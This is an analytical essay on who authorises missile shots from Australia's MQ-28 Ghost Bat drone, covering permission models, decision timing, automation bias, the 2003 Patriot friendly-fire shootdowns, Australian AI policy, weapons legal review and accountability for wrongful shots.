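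The operator may have held delegated authority and needed nobody else's agreement. The mission commander may have decided and told the operator to send the order. Or the Wedgetail's crew may have relayed a decision made by a headquarters on the ground. The drone would have received the same message in each case, and Boeing could have described all three in the same words.

Later reports have made the operator's authority sound more certain than it is. Boeing described the operator's role as "engagement oversight", which could mean only watching the attack and stopping it if necessary. Air Data News' *Australia’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat conducts first autonomous air-to-air missile shot* changed this to responsibility for "engagement authority". Defense-Aerospace wrote that the E-7A crew "cleared the engagement", which could involve several people. Both outlets seem to have paraphrased the official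 accounts, so their wording isn't independent evidence.

Before a live shot on a test range, range staff normally check that the danger area is empty, and they can halt the test. Even an operator with full authority over the drone therefore probably needed clearance from someone on the ground. In a war, rules of engagement would replace that clearance, and Australia has not published any for the Ghost Bat.

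If the operator has to ask a headquarters for permission to fire, two fast jets get much closer to each other before the answer arrives. Letting the operator decide avoids that delay, but the headquarters may know something the crew doesn't, for example that a neutral country is sending a transport aircraft through the area.

### Permission, judgement and release

Firing a missile involves permitting the shot, judging whether it is right, and physically releasing the missile. Authority to permit the shot depends on orders, while the judgment depends on evidence about the target. A fighter pilot with delegated authority can do all three in a couple of seconds, but with a Ghost Bat they may be divided among several people and a computer.

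Suppose a headquarters permits attacks on hostile aircraft north of a certain line. A Super Hornet crew concludes that an aircraft ahead is hostile. The operator on the Wedgetail relies on that conclusion and orders the drone to fire, and the drone's software releases the missile. The aircraft turns out to be an airliner. The headquarters never saw it, the fighter crew did not permit the shot, the operator did not identify the target, and the software followed a valid order. The people involved may each reasonably believe that someone else made the mistake. The law on attacks determines who is legally responsible.

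The Super Hornet's crew apparently had no authority over the Ghost Bat's missile in December 2025, but the shot depended on their identification of the target. The operator could still have checked that identification in some ways without seeing the target up close. A friendly flight plan through that area, a transponder reply or an implausible speed would have been reasons to wait. Such checks work well for catching an order that refers to the wrong track, but are less useful if the fighter crew has looked at the right aircraft and misjudged what it is.

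In an American test over the Mojave Desert in July 2026, Anduril's YFQ-44A, a prototype CCA, fired an AIM-120 missile at a simulated target. According to New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026), a supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire, and the drone's computer then took over again to release the missile.

New Atlas's further claim that the drone did most of the work of locating the target is doubtful. Anduril's Mark Shushnar told Breaking Defense (2026) that the company's software had "ingested a target track" before an operator gave the drone its task, which suggests that the track came from elsewhere. The target was also digital, so the drone's sensors had no aircraft to find.

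### One shot, a set of conditions, or a veto

The narrowest permission covers one shot at one named target. For example, an operator might allow a drone to fire a single missile at track 412 within the next 20 seconds. The operator can examine that track, ask the fighter crew about it and see what else is nearby. Boeing's account of the December shot fits this kind of permission, since it refers to one target. New Atlas' *Boeing’s Ghost Bat drone drops first precision bomb over California* describes the 2026 bomb test in a way that also fits.

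A conditional permission covers any target that meets a description, within a set area and time. At 1.30 a.m., for example, a commander might allow drones to attack anything that enters a certain stretch of airspace between 2 and 3 a.m., flies faster than 700 km/h, heads south and doesn't answer a transponder challenge. The commander still uses judgement, but at least half an hour before any shot, and about a description instead of a particular aircraft.

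At 2.40 an airliner with a broken transponder might turn south to avoid a storm, and it would then meet every condition. Somebody looking at its track might notice that it had followed an airway for the past hour, but the commander could not have known this at 1.30. The conditions could exclude aircraft that have recently followed an airway, but an enemy aircraft could follow one too.

The danger of a conditional permission also depends on the traffic, so the same conditions could be reasonable over an empty ocean but reckless near an airport. Suppose the conditions match every hostile aircraft and 2 per cent of all others. If two hostile aircraft and 50 others pass through, the drones will on average attack the two hostile ones and one of the others, so a third of their targets will be wrong. If the airspace is closed and only five others pass through with the two hostile aircraft, the expected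 number of wrong targets falls to 0.1, or about 5 per cent of the total.

With a veto, the software proposes a specific shot and goes ahead unless a person objects in time. The person can examine the actual target, as with a single-shot permission, but silence now counts as agreement. This is dangerous when several drones propose shots at once, because the operator may not have time to check every target. Suppose three drones do so, each with a 30-second limit like the one in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, and the operator needs 20 seconds per target. After 30 seconds, the operator has checked the first target and half-checked the second, so the second drone fires before its target is fully checked and the third fires at a target the operator has not looked at.

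If each shot had needed approval instead, two of the drones would have waited, and might have missed their chance to attack or been shot down. A veto makes sense when missing a target is worse than hitting the wrong one, as with cruise missiles approaching a ship in airspace without airliners. Over a busy airway, hitting the wrong target is usually worse.

Officials don't always make clear which kind of permission they mean. In DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’*, an article about how American pilots would authorise drones to attack, an Air Force official named Jobe said that weapons use would involve "a human on the loop". That usually means a person can veto an attack, but he may have meant only that a person would be involved. General Dale White, who oversees major American weapons programmes, said of the July 2026 test that drones could carry out an attack "autonomously within pilot-defined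 parameters". That could mean that the pilot approves one shot with limits, or that the pilot sets standing conditions under which the drone may fire. Asking what the drone does if the person does nothing would help clarify either official's statement.

### A time budget for one shot

New Atlas gives the Ghost Bat's top speed as Mach 0.9, which is about 265 metres a second at high altitude. If an enemy jet flies straight at it at the same speed, the distance between them shrinks by 530 metres every second, so they close a 40-kilometre gap in about 75 seconds.

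In the example below, the drone requests permission to fire when the enemy is 40 kilometres away. The operator is still handling requests that two other drones sent just before. All the delays are assumptions, because Boeing and the RAAF have not published any measurements.

| Step | Assumed time | Time since the request | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request reaches the Wedgetail | 1 second | 1 second | 39.5 km |
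| The operator deals with two other drones | 40 seconds | 41 seconds | 18.3 km |
| The operator checks the target and decides | 20 seconds | 61 seconds | 7.7 km |
| The permission reaches the drone | 1 second | 62 seconds | 7.1 km |
| The drone prepares and releases the missile | 3 seconds | 65 seconds | 5.6 km |

The drone fires its missile when the two aircraft are about ten seconds from passing each other. With no other drones ahead of it in the queue, it could have fired after 25 seconds, at a distance of almost 27 kilometres. The data link adds only two seconds in total, but each drone ahead in the queue adds 20 seconds, during which the two aircraft get 10.6 kilometres closer.

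Even with no queue, the drone may not get to fire first. If the enemy pilot fires at 30 kilometres, he does so 19 seconds after the drone's request, just before the operator finishes checking. Cutting the check to 5 seconds would save 15 seconds, or about 8 kilometres, but the check is the only step in which a person considers whether the shot is right.

The crew has more time if it starts early. A jet that the Wedgetail detects at 400 kilometres needs more than 11 minutes to get within 40 kilometres of the drone, if the drone is near the Wedgetail and the two jets close at the same speed. The crew could identify the jet and choose a drone to attack it long before that drone sent a request to fire. The last check would then mostly be to confirm that nothing had changed.

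That works against an enemy who flies high and straight, but less well against a stealthy jet or one that comes out from behind mountains 40 kilometres away. The drone could gain time by turning away, because the distance stops shrinking if both aircraft fly in the same direction at the same speed. But it would lose its good position for a shot and might leave the area it was supposed to protect.

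### Whether the operator would refuse

Human approval is a useful check only if the person would refuse a bad shot. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied a simpler version of this problem in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students in a simulated flight task monitored gauges that were always right. Some also had a computer that pointed out events and recommended what to do, and it was usually right.

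When the computer failed to point out an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those who had only the gauges. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

If 5 out of every 100 targets that a drone proposed were wrong, and the operator approved 65 per cent of those wrong targets, the drone would still fire at about three of them. Human approval would prevent roughly a third of the mistakes, which is useful but much less than most people would expect from a human in the loop.

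The percentages themselves shouldn't be carried over to a Wedgetail. Battle managers have far more training than the students, and they know that a mistake could kill someone. But the students could always find the right answer on a gauge, while a battle manager may have only a track with an uncertain label and less than half a minute to think about it.

Faster advice doesn't necessarily improve a person's check of it. Autonomy Global's *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test* reports a claim by the American company Raft that its StarSage software, which gives directions straight to fighter pilots, had cut some decisions from minutes to seconds. The time saved would help a person examine the advice, unless commanders used it to have that person supervise more aircraft.

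An air force can measure whether its operators check proposed targets before approving a shot. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of bags. A Wedgetail simulator could propose friendly aircraft as targets among the hostile ones. A crew that approved 95 per cent of the shots at hostile aircraft and 90 per cent of those at friendly aircraft would hardly be checking, while a crew that approved the same share of shots at hostile aircraft but only 5 per cent of those at friendly aircraft would be an excellent safeguard.

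The RAAF couldn't detect this difference by counting refusals. If only 5 per cent of the proposals were bad, both crews would approve more than 90 per cent of them all. The RAAF would have to know which proposals were bad, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible in a war.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Another battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

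*PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), a summary of an investigation by the television programme *60 Minutes*, counts attacks on friendly targets in three of the 12 times the Patriot system was used. The 12 seem to be those three incidents plus nine Iraqi missiles that Patriots probably shot down. Since the battery in the third incident apparently didn't fire, a fairer count is two friendly aircraft in 11 shootdowns, which is still a terrible rate.

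A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, investigated all three incidents. It called the Patriot a "substantial success" against missiles but criticised how the army had used it. In a passage quoted by MIT Technology Review, the task force described the batteries' procedures as "largely automatic" and said the army had taught crews to rely on the software. It added that defending against heavy missile attacks would require such a design.

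Iraq fired few ballistic missiles, while the United States and its allies flew about 41,000 sorties in airspace that 62 Patriot batteries were helping to defend. With so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles, even a small chance of mislabelling an aircraft was likely to get someone killed eventually. A conditional permission to fire is dangerous in busy airspace for the same reason.

The crews had reasons to doubt their screens. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, told *60 Minutes* that the screens showed incoming missiles that didn't exist and labelled friendly aircraft as missiles. The task force wrote that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", according to SpaceNews. It also wrote that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that the task force was puzzled why nobody had fixed it, according to Arms Control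 Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

Training had made it harder for operators to act on their doubts. According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had "atrophied".

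The British military's inquiry into the Tornado's loss is especially relevant to human approval because a person decided to fire. The Patriot had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the aircraft didn't reply to an electronic challenge. The Patriot crew believed a missile was heading towards them and had about a minute to decide. Their battery had no working voice or data link to its battalion headquarters, so they couldn't easily get a wider picture.

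The inquiry concluded that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence. It also found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Having a human in the loop was not enough to prevent the mistake, because the system had mislabelled the aircraft and the crew had very little time to respond to a believable threat to their lives.

The task force proposed more operator involvement, with changes to the software, displays and training. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* similarly argues that operators, not the automation, should make the final decision to shoot, and that they need the expertise to do it. Adding an approval button would give operators the decision without the expertise. In CNAS's *Patriot Wars*, a researcher with more than 35 years' experience with the system wrote that he had become less optimistic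 about using such automation safely.

Air defenders still shoot down friendly aircraft. India Strategic reported that Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during the American bombing of Iran, and that all six crew survived. India Strategic didn't give a cause, so the incident can't be used as evidence for or against automation.

### Deciding from outside the fight

A battle manager might well judge better than a fighter pilot whether the drone should fire. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide because they thought they were the target. A battle manager 200 kilometres behind the drone isn't in immediate danger, can see traffic that the pilot can't, and may have followed the target for ten minutes before anyone needs to shoot. If there is doubt about the target, the battle manager can ask a colleague to check it while the drone keeps its distance.

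The battle manager can also accept the loss of the drone. A pilot who holds fire too long may die, so self-defence is a strong reason to shoot at an unidentified aircraft. Because nobody is aboard a Ghost Bat, an operator who isn't sure whether a jet is hostile can wait for it to fire first, risking an expensive aircraft instead of a life. This advantage would disappear if the drone were protecting people who could be killed during the wait.

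Being far from the fight doesn't guarantee good judgement. In the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, a radar crew had a wider picture than the fighter pilots but failed to stop them from firing on the helicopters. No public trial has compared battle managers and pilots on the same doubtful targets, so the case for letting the battle manager decide rests mainly on having more time and being out of danger.

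Both could disappear, because the RAAF wants Ghost Bats to escort the Wedgetail itself. If an enemy jet gets past the fighters and heads for the Wedgetail, the operator will have to decide whether an escorting drone may fire at the jet. The operator would be aboard the aircraft under attack, with no missiles except the drone's and perhaps a minute to decide, much like the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado.

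## What Australian policy and law require

No published Australian rule requires a person to approve each missile that a Ghost Bat fires. The law of armed conflict requires care in choosing and checking a target, and defence policy requires a named official to be accountable for any artificial intelligence in the drone. Someone on the Wedgetail approved the December 2025 shot, but as far as the public record shows, this was a practice the RAAF could change.

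Unpublished orders may be stricter. Rules of engagement for a real mission could require a person to make every decision to fire, and a crew that ignored those rules could face military discipline.

### The policy on artificial intelligence

The main current document is the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in March 2026. It covers AI from initial research to disposal of the equipment. Any use of AI must be lawful, follow principles such as reliability, and have controls proportionate to the risk.

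The policy gives every AI system an Accountable Officer, an official who answers for what the system does during its current life-cycle stage. The policy's examples are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who run programmes rather than fly missions. For the Ghost Bat, this would probably be a senior officer or procurement official, not the operator on the Wedgetail. Before handing responsibility for the drone to a successor, that officer has to document its risks and limits. Everyone else, including the operator, still answers for their own contribution.

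The Accountable Officer must also ensure that people control the system suitably. The policy lists a human in the loop, a human on the loop and machines teaming with other machines as examples, but prescribes none of them. An officer could comply by requiring a person to approve every shot near a busy airway, but only requiring that a person be able to veto shots over empty ocean.

The policy may not cover all of the Ghost Bat's software. It defines AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as decisions. Software that works out its own route and firing position probably fits this definition, though a lawyer could argue that a program following fixed rules doesn't infer anything.

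The policy is also an internal rule, not an Act of Parliament. The 2024 version of the government's general AI policy excluded the defence portfolio, according to InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*. The Department of Defence therefore largely writes its own AI rules, although parliamentary committees and the national auditor can investigate how it applies them.

Official statements about the drone don't add a firmer promise. Air Marshal Chappell told reporters that the drone's custodian had provided the authority to fire, but he was describing the test and didn't cite a rule. When a journalist asked at the same event whether all the Ghost Bats would be armed, Conroy answered that they would all be able to carry missiles, according to the Australian Department of Defence. Neither man said that a person would have to approve future shots, and the written announcement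 that day didn't mention human authorisation. *From hardware to algorithms* (Veñegas, 2026) describes the military's approach as using AI to support rather than replace human judgement, which is a general aim and not a rule about missiles.

### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any member country that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers therefore have to consider both the Ghost Bat itself and how the RAAF plans to use it.

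The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Instruction Administrative Policy* (2020) made this duty an internal order. Staff had to involve the department's lawyers at every formal decision point, and a new or "materially modified" weapon needed a legal review before it entered service. The department had issued a newer edition by September 2022, before the 2020 edition was due to lapse in July 2023. Under the 2026 AI policy, which restates the treaty duty, staff are to seek legal advice on AI in weapons at the earliest opportunity.

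The department released the 2020 instruction under freedom of information law with most of its text blacked out. The visible parts show that reviewers consider, among other things, whether a weapon has indiscriminate effects and whether it could cause excessive harm to civilians. An AMRAAM alone should cause little difficulty, since it is already the RAAF's standard medium-range air-to-air missile. Putting it on a drone controlled from another aircraft raises harder legal questions.

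The Australian Human Rights Commission, an independent public body, gave a parliamentary subcommittee a definition of "weapon system" that includes related equipment, personnel and the means of delivery. The definition appears in the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, the report of an inquiry that held hearings in 2024. Under that definition, a review would have to examine the missile, the drone, its software, the data link and the Wedgetail crew together.

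Each part can work properly while the combination fails. Suppose the drone always attacks exactly the track it receives, but the Wedgetail's computer swaps two labels when a hostile jet passes close to an airliner. The operator approves a shot at the track labelled hostile, which is now the airliner, and the drone attacks it. Tests of the drone alone would not reveal this fault.

A review would also have to establish how quickly a cancelled permission takes effect and whether the drone can still fire if the link fails. It would need evidence about operators too, such as how often they reject a wrong target while supervising several drones.

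Sanders (2024), a lawyer who served in the Australian Army, points out in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* that testing whether a bullet hits its target at a given distance is fairly easy. With an autonomous weapon, reviewers also have to judge whether the software recognises the right objects and stops when something else enters the danger area. Sanders says that the acceptable standard of performance is a policy decision.

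If Australia allowed no more than one wrong target in 1,000 shots, it would need about 3,000 simulated shots without a mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate was within that limit. A computer can run that many by itself, but a human crew would need months to complete them.

Software updates create another difficulty, because Boeing wants to insert new autonomy software quickly. A new colour on the operator's display would hardly count as a material change, but a new method of matching tracks probably would. The visible text of the instruction doesn't specify which changes are material. If updates arrived every month and each review took three months, the RAAF would have to keep flying old software or have its lawyers approve certain kinds of change in advance.

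The official accounts of the December shot don't mention a legal review of the Ghost Bat. Countries don't have to disclose the results of these reviews, so one may well exist. The Human Rights Commission complained to the subcommittee about the lack of a disclosure requirement, and added that no mechanism enforces the duty to conduct a review. The Department of Defence told the same inquiry that it reviews weapons before acquiring them and before using them in operations, and won't deploy one that it can't use lawfully. Under that practice, some review should have come before the orders for operational Ghost Bats, and all legal review should be complete before the missions planned for 2028.

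### Control spread over nine stages

In March 2019 Australia submitted a paper on its "system of control" to the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The idea is that people control a weapon throughout its life, not only when it fires. Sanders gives the example of a soldier's rifle. Before the soldier pulls the trigger, a government has chosen the rifle, testers have checked it, instructors have trained the soldier, and orders have limited when to shoot.

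*Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) lists the Australian paper's nine stages. The right-hand column below applies them to a Ghost Bat under a Wedgetail's command, using examples that are not from the Australian paper.

| Stage | What it could mean for the Ghost Bat |
|---|---|
| 1. Legal and policy framework | The law of armed conflict and the AI policy set limits on the drone's use |
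| 2. Design and development | Engineers make the software refuse to fire without a current permission |
| 3. Testing, evaluation and review | Testers try the drone, missile and Wedgetail console together, and lawyers do the Article 36 review |
| 4. Acceptance, training and certification | The RAAF accepts the drone and qualifies operators to command it |
| 5. Pre-deployment selection | A commander decides whether the mission suits an armed drone or needs a fighter |
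| 6. Weapon use parameters | Planners set the area, hours and kinds of target for which the drone may fire |
| 7. Pre-deployment certification and training | The crew rehearses with the software and orders it will use |
| 8. Strategic and military controls for the use of force | Rules of engagement name who may approve a shot, and that person approves or refuses it |
| 9. After-action evaluation | Investigators compare the recorded tracks and orders with what happened |

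Outsiders can see little of this. The December shot was part of stage three testing and showed one way to give permission in stage eight. It is unclear what an operator would need to pass in stage four, or what limits planners would set in stage six.

Seven of the nine stages are normally over before a particular target appears, and the ninth comes after the shot. Someone can therefore judge the actual attack only at stage eight, and standing orders could meet that stage's requirements without anyone making that judgment. Sanders accepts this, writing that with suitable design and limits on deployment, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes without human intervention after the decision to deploy it.

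Critics think this leaves out the most important judgement. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2020), working with the International Committee of the Red Cross, asked how to preserve the human role in decisions about "specific attacks". Roff and Moyes (2016) argue in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* that someone who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, isn't really exercising human control. The Human Rights Commission likewise asked for an "informed" human in the loop and a ban on lethal technology that can't work with one.

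The concern is that the Ghost Bat's designers, testers and planners could all do their jobs well and still fail to foresee a case such as an airliner leaving its route one night to avoid a storm.

Supporters of the system can reply that earlier controls should keep the drone out of such a situation. Sanders notes that if software can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage, a limit set during programming or deployment can bar it from strikes that require this judgement. For example, the RAAF could allow conditional permissions only in closed airspace. Good early controls also help the person who makes the final decision, and the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado lacked much of that help.

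The reply is convincing where commanders can keep civilian aircraft away. It is much weaker over a busy airway, where important facts may emerge a minute before the shot. In that setting, the RAAF would need both good early controls and an informed person at the final stage. The 2019 paper's approach allows for both but does not guarantee that the person will be informed.

No new treaty has settled how autonomous weapons should be regulated. Before the 2019 talks, Australia's position was that a ban was premature and that uncontrolled systems had no military use, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva's *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*. In 2015 an Australian Senate committee recommended supporting international efforts to regulate autonomous weapons, according to Devitt and Copeland, but the later parliamentary subcommittee concluded that existing law was adequate.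 SafeGround's *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a campaign group's primer, says that the UN expert group has been unable to reach a meaningful outcome.

A working paper for the talks, United Nations (2022), focused particularly on weapons whose operator doesn't identify a specific target before activating them. That description wouldn't cover the December shot if the operator approved one identified track, but it would probably cover a shot fired under a conditional permission.

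American policy is more specific, but it doesn't require approval of every shot either. The January 2023 edition of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the directive, a weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous. One that selects its own targets is autonomous and, with some exceptions, needs approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, notes that such definitions depend on how far a person supervises or contributes to the choice of target. The December shot looks semi-autonomous, but a Ghost Bat with a broad conditional permission might need the senior review. The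 directive also prohibits a semi-autonomous weapon from selecting a new target after losing its link, while the Australian AI policy asks only for "provisions for the risk of failure". The directive is an internal order that the Pentagon can change without Congress, and it may have done so since 2023.

### Precautions before a shot

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose methods that limit harm to civilians. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If it becomes clear that the target is civilian, the attack must stop.

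These detailed duties mainly concern attacks that could harm civilians on land. For combat in the air, the article requires "all reasonable precautions", a looser phrase. The fuller duties would still matter if a missile or burning wreckage might fall on a town. Outside war the rules are tighter, because the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, bars countries from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

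When Australia joined the protocol in 1991, it declared that commanders have to decide based on the information available to them at the time. The law therefore judges an operator on what a reasonable person could have known before firing, even if the target later turns out to be an airliner.

Moving the decision to a Wedgetail may raise that standard, because its crew has more information than a fighter pilot. A court could ask why nobody used that information. In a case like the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, an investigator might reasonably treat the transponder replies on the radar crew's consoles as available information, even if nobody had noticed them.

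What is feasible also depends on other people's earlier decisions. If a commander gives one operator six drones and three request permission at once, the operator may not have time to examine each target. The operator could truthfully say that a longer check wasn't feasible, but the commander would have to explain the workload. E-International Relations' *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS* treats military command and control as the way countries keep their use of force lawful. On that view, the number of drones per operator is a legal question as well as a practical one.

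### Who could answer for a wrongful shot

A Super Hornet crew could mistake an airliner for a hostile aircraft, leading the Wedgetail's operator to order a drone to shoot it down. If the drone destroyed the airliner, the honest mistake would be unlikely to amount to a war crime under Australia's Criminal Code, even if hundreds of people died. For war crimes such as attacking civilians, prosecutors generally have to prove intention, knowledge or recklessness. The Defence Force Discipline Act 1982 has a lower threshold, under which negligent performance of a duty can be an offence.

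The operator's legal position would depend heavily on what the console showed. If it showed a matching flight plan and the operator never checked it, that might be negligent. Noticing the plan and firing anyway would be far more serious. But if nothing looked unusual and the fighter crew sounded certain, the operator would have a strong defence.

The mission commander could be responsible for approving the shot personally, or for knowingly leaving the operator with too much to do. Under the Criminal Code, commanders can also be liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew about the crimes, or were reckless about them, and failed to take reasonable steps. This liability requires a crime by a subordinate, so it wouldn't apply if a software fault caused the shot and no person committed a crime.

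Someone else's approval of the shot wouldn't excuse a careless identification by the Super Hornet's crew. They might have been negligent if they reported a guess as a certainty. If they recognised the airliner after the permission went out, had time to warn the operator and stayed silent, they would have to explain why.

People at a headquarters could be responsible if they approved the shot or wrote the conditions for it. An order to attack anything fast and silent in an area containing a known airway would be hard to defend. Their position would be stronger if their order excluded the airway and the crew ignored it.

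Boeing, the software supplier, is the least likely to face a war crimes charge, because an engineer who accidentally leaves a fault in a program doesn't intend to kill anyone. Boeing might owe money under its contract or ordinary liability law, and hiding a known fault could lead to other charges. If Boeing had disclosed the fault and the Accountable Officer had accepted it, investigators would turn to that officer.

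Perhaps no individual would be guilty. The Human Rights Commission warned the subcommittee of a "responsibility vacuum" around weapons that select their own targets. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, replied that a country is responsible for a system it chooses to use, even when no person had the intent that criminal law requires. The subcommittee agreed. Additional Protocol I supports his view because it makes a country responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and liable for compensation where the case demands it. Holding the country responsible could help the victims' families, but it wouldn't show which person or program had to change before the next flight.

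Blame could also fall on the wrong person. Devitt and Copeland mention the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of "moral crumple zones", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a larger system's failure. An operator who had 20 seconds to check someone else's identification would be an obvious candidate for such blame. Sanders sees the opposite danger, that everyone involved in the system of control assumes someone else is responsible for legal compliance.

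Good records reduce both risks. Devitt and Copeland describe a method from Australian defence scientists in which organisations should be able to "rewind" a decision after a bad outcome. For the Ghost Bat, this would mean storing each permission along with the software version, the voice calls and the track as it appeared on the operator's screen. An investigator with only the drone's log could prove that the Wedgetail had sent permission to fire, but not what the operator had seen before sending it.

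## Battle manager, fighter pilot or ground station

Neither Australian policy nor the law of armed conflict specifies where a Ghost Bat's controller must sit. The RAAF could choose an operator on a Wedgetail, a fighter crew near the drone, or someone in a ground station. The distances in this comparison are rough guesses and would vary with the mission.

| | Wedgetail operator | Fighter crew | Ground station operator |
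|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to spare | Doesn't fly the aircraft and has colleagues to help | Very little in a single-seat jet during combat | Flies nothing and can work in shifts |
| Distance from the drone | 200 to 400 km | 10 to 50 km | Up to thousands of kilometres |
| Link to the drone | Long direct link, or a satellite | Short direct link | Satellite or relay beyond the horizon |
| Exposure to attack | Large, unarmed and easy to detect when its radar is on | Close to the enemy, but agile and armed | Can't dodge, but can be far from the enemy |
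| Effect of losing the controller | Many aircraft also lose their radar picture and battle managers | The drones nearby need a new controller | Another station can take over if it has a link |

### Fighter pilots with a tablet

The US Air Force wants fighter pilots to direct its CCAs, starting with those flying the single-seat F-22 stealth fighter. Several other fighters may follow, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*.

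In October 2025 an F-22 pilot over Nevada used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 Avenger, a General Atomics jet drone standing in for a CCA. General Atomics paid for the flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit* dates the flight to 17 October, while StratPost's *F-22 Commands Drone During LMT, GA-ASI MUM-T Tests* repeats General Atomics' date of 21 October. One date may be wrong, or the companies may have flown twice.

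Lockheed Martin (2025), which makes the F-22 and helped run the trial, praised the trial's "simple and intuitive interfaces in the cockpit". But Michael Atwood, who runs advanced programmes at General Atomics, had earlier flown in a jet with a tablet and found it "really hard to fly the airplane, let alone the weapon system" while also thinking about where the drone was and what it would do next.

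Atwood made the remark in 2024 on The Merge, a defence podcast, and TWZ quoted it in November 2025. The episode was probably *Anduril & General Atomics CCAs*, which lists him as a guest. He was therefore describing an experiment that took place before the F-22 flight.

Atwood's company, General Atomics, had worked on tablet controls for years, which makes his admission more believable. But it also develops software that lets drones fly with fewer orders, so he had a commercial reason to criticise detailed control from a cockpit. John Clark, who then ran Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, made a milder point in September 2024, saying touch screens might be the fastest way to start experimenting but not the final design.

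An F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 again in February 2026, this time in California and through Autonodyne's Bashi interface. The pilot moved waypoints and ordered manoeuvres, patrols and simulated attacks, according to AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026). The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) reports that the F-22 carried the latest version of the government's reference autonomy software.

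SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* (2026) reported that this arrangement had replaced the tablet and gave "more seamless control", but cited no measurement. The tablet may not have been replaced. General Atomics had called the October device a "Pilot Vehicle Interface (PVI) tablet", so Bashi, another pilot-vehicle interface, could be new software on a similar screen.

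The next step was to direct one of the drones that the Air Force is buying. In *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, Stassis (2026) reported that an airborne F-22 pilot had sent broad orders to Anduril's YFQ-44A that October. According to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, the pilot directed only one drone, and the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or the simulated combat tasks.

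Neither the companies nor the Air Force has published a measurement of the pilot's workload on any of these flights. Even simple figures would help, such as how often the pilot missed a radio call or strayed from the assigned height, with and without a drone to direct. The most direct public evidence about the pilot's workload is Atwood's remark, which gives only his impression of a single flight.

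*GA-ASI and US Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming* describes a General Atomics test in which an F-35 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to send commands to an airborne MQ-20 while the F-35 was on the ground. This tested the link and the software, but not whether a pilot could use them in combat.

### A short link and a busy cockpit

A fighter's link to the drone is harder to jam than a Wedgetail's because the fighter is closer. The strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter 20 kilometres from the drone delivers a signal 225 times stronger than an identical one 300 kilometres away. A Wedgetail has room for a more powerful transmitter and a larger antenna, which would reduce the difference, but an enemy would still generally need a stronger or closer jammer to jam the fighter's link.

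A fighter pilot is busiest when the drones are. A pilot who sees a missile coming will turn hard and ignore the tablet, perhaps just when a Ghost Bat needs permission to fire. The drone could continue its last task, but it would have to hold fire until someone approved the shot.

Australia's Super Hornets offer a partial solution because they have a second seat for a weapon systems officer, who could direct the drones while the pilot flies. TWZ published a photograph from an earlier Lockheed Martin test that shows a touch screen for drone control in the back seat of a small jet. Controlling drones would add to the officer's work of managing the radar and weapons, but Atwood's complaint about flying the aircraft at the same time would no longer apply.

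The RAAF has only 24 two-seat Super Hornets, however, and 72 single-seat F-35As. The F-22 used in the American trials also has one seat, so those trials are a better guide to most of Australia's fighters than to the Super Hornet, which flew in the December 2025 missile shot.

### A human decision and an automatic firing sequence

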